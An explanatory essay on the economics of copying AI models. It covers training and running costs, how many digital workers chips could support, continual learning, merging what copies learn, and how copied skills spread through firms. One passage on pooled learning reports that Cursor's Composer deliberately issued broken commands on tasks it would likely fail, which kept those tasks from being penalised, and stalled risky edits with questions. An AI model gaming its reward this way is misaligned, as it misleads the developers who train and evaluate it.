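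Skill files bring back the first half of Romer's problem, because somebody has to write the know-how down. *SkillsBench* (2026), a test of such files on 86 tasks, found that files prepared by people raised the share of tasks completed by about 16 percentage points on average. Files that the models wrote for themselves gave no gain on average. Learning from a skill file therefore takes almost no work, but writing one is still about as hard as it was for the carpenter.

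### Hanson's cost rule

The economist Robin Hanson worked out what copying would do to wages while thinking about a different technology. Brain emulations, or "ems", would be computer models of particular human brains, scanned in enough detail to do the same work as the originals. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he considered a world that can build em computers in large numbers and quickly. The wage for each type of job must then fall to

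wage = h + T/n + m

where h is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em, T is the cost of training an em for the job and n is the number of trained copies. The last term, m, is whatever extra payoff it takes to get two ems to compete for that type of job.

In an example with invented numbers, a training run costs $1 billion and each copy costs $10,000 a year to run, while every worker in a human trade needs $50,000 of training.

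| Copies or workers | AI training cost per copy | AI training plus one year's running, per copy | Human training cost per worker | Human training cost in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $110,000 | $50,000 | $0.5 billion |
| 1 million | $1,000 | $11,000 | $50,000 | $50 billion |
| 2 million | $500 | $10,500 | $50,000 | $100 billion |
| 10 million | $100 | $10,100 | $50,000 | $500 billion |

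Doubling the number of copies from 1 million to 2 million halves the training cost per copy, while the running cost stays at $10,000 each. Adding more copies beyond that saves little per copy, because running costs already make up over 95 per cent of the total. Doubling the number of human workers, by contrast, doubles the amount of training needed. In a small trade with fewer than 20,000 copies, however, the training cost per copy is higher than the cost of training a human worker.

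The training cost per hour of work also depends on how long the training is used. A person can spread $50,000 of training over perhaps 80,000 hours of work, or about 63 cents an hour. Suppose the developer replaces its model after a year, and each of a million copies has worked 40 hours a week. The training then costs 48 cents an hour, only slightly less than for the person. AI has two larger advantages in this example. The millionth copy is ready as soon as the first, and a copy needs hardware, while a person needs a living wage. Hanson expects cheap hardware to push the wages of brain emulations far below what people need to survive.

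The third term is easy to overlook. Once two developers have both paid for training, each gains by undercutting the other as long as the price covers h. Price competition could then stop either from recovering its training cost, T. A second developer that foresees this will stay out unless it expects an extra payoff, and if it stays out, the first can keep charging more than its costs. Epoch AI's guesses about current margins fit this account. It guesses that Moonshot, which gives its weights away, sold Kimi K2.6 at close to the cost of serving it, while OpenAI kept about half of what it charged for GPT models.

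### Which skills are worth training

A person's training has to pay for itself through what it adds to one career's output, while the cost of training a model, T, can be recovered across all n copies. Training the model pays if T is less than n × v, where v is the extra value from each copy. One tax adviser could not earn back the cost of a $100 million education, but spread over a million copies of a model, that cost is $100 per copy, and the training pays if it saves each copy a few costly mistakes.

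In *What fully automated firms will look like*, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Dwarkesh Patel argues that a firm could sensibly give its AI workers the equivalent of a PhD in every relevant field, decades of business case studies and detailed knowledge of every system it uses, because thousands of copies would share the cost. He expects firms to use smaller distilled models for particular jobs, with different complex skills but much the same factual knowledge, because facts take up little room in the weights. A skill that few copies need could still be worth teaching by a cheaper method. For example, a company with 50 copies working on an obsolete payroll system would write a skill file before paying for a training run.

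Copying could also change how firms divide work. As Chatterji and colleagues explain, companies have long arranged their work so that only difficult problems reach experts, whose time is scarce. A firm that can copy its best expert has less need to do this. Patel imagines firms copying whole teams that have worked well together, and Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of a single AI chief executive. This is a guess about systems much better than today's, but the cost rule does imply that firms would spend the most on roles where extra thinking is most valuable. Patel suggests that Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computation for its AI chief executive alone.

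He also writes that once a firm has one engineer as good as Google's Jeff Dean, "the marginal copy costs pennies". He is right about making the copy, but running it costs dollars an hour at current prices. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives that model's speed as 77 tokens a second. A copy that writes without pause at that speed produces about 278,000 tokens an hour, which cost $2.78. An agent also has to reread files and its own earlier steps. If it reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, and four-fifths of them qualify for the 90 per cent discount on recently processed text, reading adds $3.89 an hour.

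That comes to about $6.70 an hour, or $14,000 for a year of 40-hour weeks. At that rate, five cents buys 27 seconds of work. The price includes other companies' profits, but even without them the cost is more than pennies. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, an essay from early 2026, puts the cost of chips, power and buildings for one digital employee at $125 a month, or 78 cents per working hour.

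A dollar or even $7 an hour is still very little for skilled work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compares the $1 to $10 that GPT-5 might cost on a debugging task with $50 to $100 for an engineer who needs an hour to do it. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued for two years, the cost of an hour of work at today's standard would fall from $6.70 to 4 cents, which Patel's pennies would cover. Firms that wanted the best model available then would probably pay more.

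### How many workers the chips could run

Estimates of how many digital workers existing chips can support vary widely, chiefly because researchers disagree about how much computation one worker needs. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, so by that measure OpenAI could deploy 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate an eight-hour day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which reduces the number of workers to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods gave an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

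*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* gives a similar figure of 6.8 million for the whole world. The calculation starts with 6 million chips equivalent to NVIDIA's H200 and assigns 60 per cent of them to running models. Eight chips together produce 3,000 tokens a second, but half of that capacity is kept in reserve for busy periods. Each worker needs 100 tokens a second, so eight chips support 15 workers.

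The chip count is probably too low. Epoch AI counted 3.4 million of NVIDIA's newer GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, and these supplied only about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Even if each were no better than an H200, the world's total would equal at least 8.5 million H200s.

The amount of text each worker has to process at once matters even more. Epoch AI estimates that those 3.4 million chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens, 6 billion at 25,000 tokens and 500 million at 128,000. At 100 tokens a second per worker, and with no idle capacity, they could run 200 million, 60 million or 5 million workers respectively, which is forty times as many on short tasks as on very long ones.

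Operators can also run more copies by letting each one work more slowly. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real programming sessions and adds agents to a system until they miss a target speed of between 20 and 180 tokens a second, depending on the setting. NVIDIA reports that at the fastest setting its GB300 racks ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200, so the true gap may be smaller.

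The largest recent estimate includes chips that manufacturers have not yet delivered. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used the supply of high-speed memory, which limits chip production, to project how many chips companies could build from 2025 through 2027. They then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 full-time employees. On that basis, agents on these chips could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees if they used the most capable models, or about 8 billion if they used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

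| Estimate | Hardware | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million (0.4 to 300 million) |
| *How Many Digital Employees*, early 2026 | 60 per cent of the world's AI chips | 6.8 million |
| Li and Bye, leading models | Chips built from 2025 through 2027 | 140 to 700 million |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same chips | 8 billion |

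That many workers would need buyers for their time. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of this computing power served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If their revenue keeps growing fivefold each year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Either demand will grow faster than that, prices will fall, or companies will use many of the chips for something else, such as research.

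An hour of an agent's time also does not equal an hour of an employee's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a test from November 2026 in which six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

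## Knowledge learned on the job, which a copy does not arrive with

Copying a model reproduces only what it has already learned. Much of the knowledge a job requires is about one firm, its people and its systems, which general training doesn't cover. A company accountant has to know which supplier always bills late, who must approve an unusual payment and why last year's books don't match the bank records. Every copy of an accounting model, however good, would lack this knowledge on its first day.

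New human employees lack this knowledge too. Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* repeats a common remark among employers that new staff take six months or more to become worth their cost. But people pick up this knowledge as they work, whereas a released model's weights normally stay fixed however long its copies work.

### Four ways for a released model to learn

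*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, describes learning after release with one formula:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the weights, s is whatever the system keeps outside the weights, e is new experience and U is the procedure that learns from it. Developers can change s, θ or both.

The quickest way to give a model this knowledge is to put it in the context window, the text the model can consider at once. In an earlier essay, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel describes writing with a model. Its first few paragraphs were all bad, but after he replaced them with his own, its suggestions became good. The improvement disappeared when the session ended, and no other copy received it.

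Context also takes up a lot of memory. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an older open model, stores 320 kilobytes for each token it reads in a session, about 35 million times as much as its weights store per token of training text. Six months of work comes to about 30 million tokens at 240,000 tokens a day, the rate Epoch AI used for a person's thinking. Llama 3 would need 9.6 terabytes to hold them for a single copy, more than the memory of 30 NVIDIA GB300 chips. Newer designs use less memory per token.

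Stored notes last longer, because the agent writes what it has learned into files that later sessions load or search. Any copy that can open the files benefits from what they contain. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a scheduled process called "dreaming" that reviews past sessions, looks for repeated mistakes and for preferences that a team shares, and reorganises the notes without changing the model's weights.

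Fine-tuning trains a model's weights, or an add-on to them, on one customer's examples. Every copy that loads the tuned version gets the improvement. However, training on new material can overwrite older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Add-ons reduce this risk, but they suit small changes, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* suggests that they could hardly teach a model an unrelated skill.

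Finally, a developer can pool the experience of all its users and update the weights they share. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its programming agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts their reactions into scores, adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it. In a trial, the agent's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the user's code, and users' dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

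| Method | How long the gain lasts | Which copies receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Until the session ends | Only the copy in that session |
| Stored notes | As long as the files exist, even after a change of model | All copies with access to the files |
| Fine-tuning for one customer | Until the customer changes models | All copies that load the tuned version |
| Updates from pooled usage | Until later training overwrites it | All users' copies |

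### Patel's argument

Patel thinks AI developers are betting on the wrong kind of training. They train models on millions of tasks with checkable answers and hope that general problem-solving skill will follow. A model trained this way might learn any job within a session, so its weights would never need to change at work. The model learns very little from each training example, and Patel puts its sample efficiency at a millionth of a human's. Developers can accept this because they pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

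Patel objects that developers must be able to repeat a task many times under identical conditions, as well as check the answer. This is easy in programming, where a thousand agents can each work on their own copy of the same project. It is harder with ordinary websites. Amazon, for example, would soon block a thousand agents practising the same purchase. Patel thinks this partly explains why AI has been slower to master everyday computer use than programming. Developers can build imitation websites, but nobody can rerun an election, a court case or the founding of a company thousands of times, and one attempt may take months or years to produce results.

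A model has to learn skills like these from small amounts of real experience. It can do so within a session, but the lessons take up a lot of space and are soon lost. Patel concludes that they must go into the weights, as human learning goes into the brain. But updating the weights takes far more examples than one workplace supplies. He says this is why every successful product with online learning, in which a model keeps training on live use, has taught the model the same thing across millions of users.

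His example is Cursor's Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified scoring rule. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score from a suggestion is

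0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. After training, Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. From this enormous supply of examples, Tab had mostly learned when to show nothing.

The example fits Patel's argument but doesn't prove it. Cursor wanted one model for all its users and had plenty of data, so it didn't need to find out how few examples would be enough. It does report that Composer's training signal is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organisations, which would test his claim directly.

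### Getting a session's lessons into the weights

One remedy that Patel discusses is on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from a more experienced version of itself. Suppose an agent has spent a week discovering that one supplier's invoices count sales tax twice. The teacher is the model with that week's record in its context, and the student is the same model without the record. The student attempts a task, and the training procedure compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next token. It then adjusts the student's weights to reduce

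L = Σₜ D[p(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), p(· | c, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

where x is the task, y is the student's attempt, c is the record of the week and D measures the gap between two sets of probabilities. When the student reaches the tax line, the teacher gives a high probability to checking for a duplicate, and the update moves the student the same way. After enough of these updates, the student should check without needing the record.

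The method needs no outside judge to score the attempt. It also gets more feedback from each attempt, because an answer of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 comparisons, while ordinary reinforcement learning might provide a single score. Patel expects the updates to be small and well targeted, which should reduce forgetting. However, once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt follows a path the teacher would never have taken. The teacher may be able to fix this by rewriting the attempt from the mistake onward. But the student can't learn anything the teacher didn't learn during the session.

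Patel's more speculative remedy is for the model to build a simulation of its workplace and practise there. He also calls this "dreaming", but unlike Anthropic's process, it would change the model's weights. His precedent is EfficientZero, a game-playing system that plays dozens of imagined games for every step in the real one. If it and a human novice each spent two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, EfficientZero would probably win. A company is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and the model would learn bad habits from mistakes in the simulation and repeat them at work.

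Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent might work with someone for a week, receive a thumbs up, and then have what it learned distilled into the shared model.

### Could notes be enough?

Some critics doubt that the weights need to change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in response to Patel's earlier essay that developers had barely begun to use long contexts, searchable records and software tools that agents write for themselves. Patel had compared relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once and then writing instructions for the next. Mowshowitz replied that a user can have the same student try as often as necessary, with far more instructions than a person could read.

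A rough calculation supports the critics for jobs that mainly require facts. Suppose a model can read a million tokens at once and keeps half of that free for its current task. If it adds 1,000 tokens of notes each working day, the other half will last 500 working days, or about two years. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can read the same notes.

Skills are harder to write down than facts. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that changing a model's weights could let it form new abstractions, whereas learning in context mostly draws on abilities it already has. In his reply to Patel's earlier essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that reinforcement learning could resemble human learning on the job, but that AI was still worse than people at judging its own work and learned less from each example. He saw both as differences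 of degree that were shrinking. He also thought that in many useful tasks, including programming, weak general ability limited AI more than a lack of learning on the job did.

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested a note-taking agent on 97 simulated requests from bank customers. The agent attempted each request four times and had to find the relevant rules in about 700 policy documents. After each attempt it learned whether it had succeeded and could write down a rule for next time. With the open model Mistral Large, the success rate was 1.6 times as high as without notes, and 2.6 times as high when the agent also saw the correct steps after a failure. Such corrections raised the rate for Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, from 25 to 40 per cent.

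Notes written by one model also helped another. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it read Sonnet 5's notes, and Sonnet 5's rose by 7 points when it read Mistral's. A firm could keep much of what its agents had learned when it changed model suppliers. But Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system. Their agents also faced the same requests again, which is easier than applying a lesson to a new case. Even after seeing the correct steps, Mistral Large still failed every time on 62 of the 84 requests it had never solved without notes.

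The *Continual Learning Exam* is harder because each assignment is new. It has 120 tasks, each a series of five related assignments from one profession. In one task, the agent compares two versions of a chip design, diagnoses a bug, adapts the fix, prepares the design for security approval and writes a notice for customers. Agents must pass each assignment to reach the next. They can keep notes, but their weights stay fixed. With one chance to revise each assignment, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, finished all five in 23 per cent of tasks. Across 17 systems, the median pass rate was 62.5 per cent for the first assignment and 8.3 per cent for all five.

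A system with a constant 62.5 per cent chance of passing each assignment would pass five in a row only 9.5 per cent of the time. So despite that drop, the typical agent did about as well on later assignments as on the first. The later ones had longer checklists, so the agent may have learned enough to offset the extra difficulty. We can't tell from the exam whether it did, because the exam didn't test agents with their notes erased for comparison. It also left out newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

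### Weight updates in late 2026

Narrow models can already keep learning for years. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used Bosch maintenance data on 25 product configurations that appeared over five years. Models had to learn each new configuration without forgetting the older ones, although the factory couldn't keep all its old sensor data. Continual learning methods reduced cost indicators by more than 40 per cent compared with alternatives including ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

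Language models have also improved at this, at least in experiments. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found that, on one adversarial task, weight updates carried over better to later situations than learning in context did, with less forgetting. Their system saved past experience and trained on it repeatedly, so it needed fewer new examples. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) updated a language model on a series of tasks. After five updates, the model remembered 19 per cent of the first task, or 85 per cent if earlier material was mixed into each new round. But the model became worse at learning, and in one run its score on new material fell from 0.76 to 0.38 over six tasks.

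Companies are starting to sell the tools as well. Dotson (2026) reports in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* that customers of Microsoft's Foundry platform can have experts rate and comment on records of an agent's work, and train supported models by reinforcement learning on their own organisation's data. Patel's statement that nobody had shipped separate online learning for each user may soon be out of date. It is still unclear whether an ordinary firm has enough rated examples for this to work well.

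Notes and pooled updates are already in commercial use, but a general model that gains lasting skill from the few examples one workplace provides is still a research goal. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that routine weight updates will appear first at firms with a lot of valuable work and clear feedback.

### Merging what many copies learn

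In his earlier essay, Patel wrote that solving continual learning could set off a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" even without better algorithms. Copies would learn different jobs throughout the economy, and one model would absorb all of their experience. People can't combine their experience this way, because a nurse and a tax lawyer can teach each other only at the speed of human learning.

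Merging is conceivable because the copies start with identical weights. If two of them train separate add-ons, a developer can try adding both corrections to the original matrix:

W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂.

Alternatively, the developer can collect records from all the copies and train one model on them, perhaps by self-distillation with many teachers. In a 40-hour week, a million copies gain as many hours of experience as 500 people do in 80,000-hour careers.

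How much that experience is worth depends on how similar the copies' jobs were. If 100 copies do the same job and share everything, each moves as far along the learning curve as if it had done 100 times the work. On an 80 per cent curve, this cuts unit cost by 77 per cent. If they do 100 unrelated jobs, the merged model can do all of them, but it does each no better than the copy that learned it. Real jobs fall between these extremes, and studies of factories show that experience with one product often helps little with another.

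Skills can also interfere with each other. Two add-ons may change the same numbers in opposite directions, so a model that combines them does neither job well. Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for other firms, argues that the problem gets worse as models become more general, because each update could damage more unrelated skills. People avoid much of this by specialising. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. But he and Javed also think the world is too complex for any model to learn in advance, so a merged model would still have to keep learning wherever it worked.

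Even perfect training couldn't remove conflicts between facts learned at different firms. One firm may require approval before every payment and another only for payments above $10,000. A merged model has to learn which rule belongs to which firm, and it won't have learned a new firm's rule. Merging can teach it what information to request in its first week, but somebody at the new firm still has to supply it.

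Privacy rules out some merging. A model trained on one hospital's records might reveal them to another hospital's staff. *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) notes that privacy law, rules that keep data inside a country and limits on how companies may reuse data can block large central pools of data. Firms also have commercial reasons to refuse. A chip maker that hides its methods from competitors won't want them in a model that those competitors can rent. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* quotes a customer who values keeping its agents' memory within its own workspace. Developers could pay for access or offer lower prices in return, but the most valuable know-how would probably be the hardest to buy.

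Pooling spreads bad lessons as efficiently as good ones. Composer learned to issue a broken command deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those examples and so never penalised it for them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Cursor noticed both and changed the scoring. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that safety tests done before release may no longer describe a model that has kept changing. Developers that merge frequently must therefore test frequently, which limits how quickly lessons can spread.

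### How much local knowledge can be written down?

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could never run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. He meant knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which truck will make its next journey half empty or who has surplus stock during a shortage. He thought a planner couldn't get such facts from statistics in time, so the people who knew them had to make the decisions.

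Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether this still holds if AI can do all the mental work that people do. They model two local managers, who might each run a café, and a headquarters. If only the managers can hold the local knowledge, the business as a whole does better when they own their cafés, because they can then earn more from learning what their customers like. If the knowledge can move to headquarters, central ownership is sure to do better when

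λ > 1 + 3α.

Here λ is the factor by which running the cafés together multiplies the return on effort, and α is the share of the return on a manager's effort that would remain without headquarters. If α is 0.2, central ownership is better when running the cafés together raises the return on effort by more than 60 per cent.

Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. With N cafés, of which it can handle K, the condition for identical managers becomes

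λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

For 100 cafés and the same α, coordination has to multiply returns by more than 4.8 if headquarters can handle 25 cafés, but only by more than 1.2 if it can handle all 100. Copies of a skilled model working at headquarters would raise K, the number of cafés headquarters can handle.

Knowledge learned on the job is easiest to codify, or put in a form that others can use, when records already exist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn this from sales data. AI can also train on recordings of experts at work to learn some skills that people never wrote down. Other local facts exist only in somebody's head, and an agent can get them by asking, as long as the person is willing to answer.

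Some knowledge is hard to capture with any of these methods. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention skills that depend on touch or on reading a face, unusual personal preferences, and the "long tail" of rare situations with few examples. They expect these gaps to shrink as models learn from fewer examples, so Patel's point about sample efficiency applies here too. Facts that change by the hour are a separate problem. A model can read that a delivery truck has broken down, but only after a person or a sensor has reported it, and the fact is useless by the time a developer has trained it into the weights.

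Another solution is to leave the facts where they are and copy the expertise to them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that local control may become more attractive if headquarters' knowledge can move outward, but they expect central coordination to win where the parts of a business depend heavily on one another. A copy in every café could apply expert purchasing and scheduling skills to that morning's stock and weather without sending those facts anywhere, so the café's owner could keep them private.

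People may also stop collecting local knowledge if they can't profit from it. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a manager who doesn't own the café has less to gain from studying the neighbourhood's tastes. Employees who expect an AI system to record their knowledge and pass it to their replacements have a similar reason to learn less, or to keep what they know to themselves.

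## How far and how fast copied skills spread through the economy

A copied skill raises output only where someone uses it. The possible gain is large because most firms work well below the standard of the best firms in their industry.

### What the best firms could teach the rest

*What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2011) reports that in a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets 1.92 times as much output from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th. Plants in these narrowly defined industries make similar things. *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2009) reports average ratios above five to one in those two countries.

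As a rough calculation, suppose that all plants in an industry are the same size and that the logarithm of their productivity follows a bell curve. Raising every plant below the 90th percentile to that level would then increase average productivity by about 36 per cent at the American ratio and by about 90 per cent at a ratio of five to one.

The true gain from copying skill would be smaller. Productive plants tend to be larger already, and some of the measured gap comes from better equipment, higher prices or a good location. But part of the gap comes from know-how that outsiders can supply. Bloom and co-authors (*Does Management Matter?*, 2013) gave free consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants, and the management practices the plants adopted raised their productivity by 17 per cent in the first year.

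The effect on growth depends on how long the gain takes to arrive. A gain of 36 per cent adds about 1 percentage point a year to growth if it arrives over thirty years, and about 3 points if it arrives over ten. If it arrived in a single year, the economy would grow faster that year than ever before, and growth would then return to its normal rate.

### Growth by imitation

In some economic models, all growth comes from imitation. *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time* (Lucas and Moll, 2014) describes an economy of people with different productivities. A person with productivity z who spends a fraction s of their time looking for better ideas produces (1 − s)z. Searchers meet other people at random, and when they meet someone more productive, they adopt that person's productivity.

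Let G be the share of people above some given level of productivity. If everyone searches equally hard and has α meetings a year, the model reduces to

dG/dt = αG(1 − G).

This gives an S-shaped curve. A good method spreads slowly at first, because searchers seldom meet someone who knows it, and slowly again at the end, when few people are left to learn it. The table shows how long a method takes to spread if 1 per cent of people know it at the start.

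| Meetings a year | Until half know it | Until 99 per cent know it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |
| 10 | 5.5 months | 11 months |
| 100 | 17 days | 34 days |

Lucas and Moll call knowledge of this kind "partially rival". In the short run, people need effort and luck to acquire it, but it isn't depleted as it spreads. Copying an AI model removes the need to search for the skills in its weights, which amounts to making α very large. It also removes an obstacle in a variation of their model, where people can learn only from others whose knowledge is not too far above their own, because the same weights run equally well for the worst and best firms in an industry.

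In *Equilibrium Imitation and Growth*, Perla and Tonetti (2014) describe a similar process among firms. Each firm either produces with the technology it has or stops producing to search for a better one among the other firms. The least productive firms have the least to lose by searching, so they do the imitating, and their decision to take that risk drives growth. Each firm that improves also makes later searches by others more rewarding, but it isn't paid for that benefit. Lucas and Moll find the same problem among individuals, who therefore search less than would be best for everyone.

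In the Lucas and Moll model, twice as many meetings would mean permanently faster growth. For AI, this would mean that copying could raise the growth rate forever without anybody discovering anything. But the result depends on their assumption that, however far the economy has come, someone always knows a better method. Perla, Tonetti and Benhabib (2014), in *The Growth Dynamics of Innovation, Diffusion, and the Technology Frontier*, point out that if the best technology has a finite productivity and nobody generates new ideas, growth must eventually stop.

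Suppose instead that best practice stands at 100 and improves by 1 per cent a year, while the average firm stands at 74 and improves at the same rate. Instant imitation lifts the average to 100, a one-off gain of about 35 per cent. The next year the average rises only to 101, because the only thing left to copy is that year's improvement.

Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti (2021), in *Reconciling Models of Diffusion and Innovation*, model an economy in which firms both innovate and adopt existing methods. Innovation widens the productivity gaps between firms, adoption narrows them, and in the long run the economy grows as fast as its fastest innovators. Adoption still affects growth because it changes the incentive to innovate. A firm that can cheaply adopt another firm's method later has less reason to develop its own, while a firm that can license its method to imitators has more. *Laggards imitate,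 leaders innovate*, a study of firm data, is broadly consistent with this model. It reports that imitation raises productivity more among laggards than among leaders, and that the effect shrinks as a firm approaches the frontier.

The one-time gain from copying depends on whether AI can pass the methods of good workers on to weaker ones, and there is direct evidence that it can.

### An assistant trained on the best agents

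In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small businesses by text chat. The company gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant's developer had trained it further on past conversations labelled with their outcomes, giving extra weight to those by the top performers. The assistant suggested replies in real time, and agents could use, edit or ignore them.

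Agents received access at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each agent's results before and after, and used agents who did not have access at the time to adjust for changes that affected everyone. Access raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 0.30, or 15 per cent. The average chat, which had taken 43 minutes, became nearly 4 minutes shorter, and customers were about as satisfied as before. Managers chose who went first, so this was not a fully randomised experiment. Estimates based on when an agent's team or office got access, rather than on the agent's own start date, showed gains at least as large.

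The gain was 36 per cent for the least skilled fifth of agents, but the most skilled fifth showed no significant gain. New agents without the assistant started at about 1.8 solved problems an hour and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5, while those with it took two months. This pattern suggests that the software was passing on the habits of the best agents, who had little to learn from their own methods. Weaker agents also began to write more like stronger ones in their chats, which supports this explanation.

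Brynjolfsson and colleagues used outages of the assistant, which lasted minutes or hours, to test whether agents had learned anything or were only reading from the screen. During outages, agents handled chats roughly 15 to 25 per cent faster than they had before they ever used the assistant. The benefit was small in outages one month after adoption but clear after three months. It appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have brought different problems at those times, but the growth in the benefit over time suggests that agents were learning.

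*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that randomly assigned a similar tool to agents who handle returns, refunds and other problems for the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The assistant made service faster and raised customers' ratings, but customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. Weaker agents again gained most, while the top fifth got lower ratings and more repeat contacts. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent longer away from each chat, which suggests that the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked.

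In both companies, a person still carried out the last step of the transfer. The agents at the software company followed only 38 per cent of the suggestions they received. Productivity rose by about 10 per cent among those who followed the fewest in their first month and by close to 25 per cent among those who followed the most, although the groups may have differed in other ways. An AI system that answered customers itself would skip this step, but it would also have to handle, without human help, the problems for which the assistant had too little training data to make a suggestion.

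### From invention to everyday use

New technologies have usually spread slowly. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention, based on data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted newer technologies faster. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) finds that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt a technology, but falling further behind in how intensively they use it.

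A developer can give the whole world access to a new AI model on the day it is released, so the lag that Comin and Hobijn measured can shrink to almost nothing. But access doesn't guarantee that people will use the model or reorganise their work around it.

Electric power is the standard example of slow reorganisation. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) describes how American factories first used electric motors to turn the same long shafts and belts that steam engines had turned. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the effect on manufacturing productivity became visible only in the 1920s.

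By late 2026, AI use was widespread in the United States, but few employees used it daily. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune) reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of businesses used AI, as did more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53 per cent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. The two surveys count different things, because employees can use AI at a firm that has not adopted it, and a single employee's use can be enough for a firm to count as a user.

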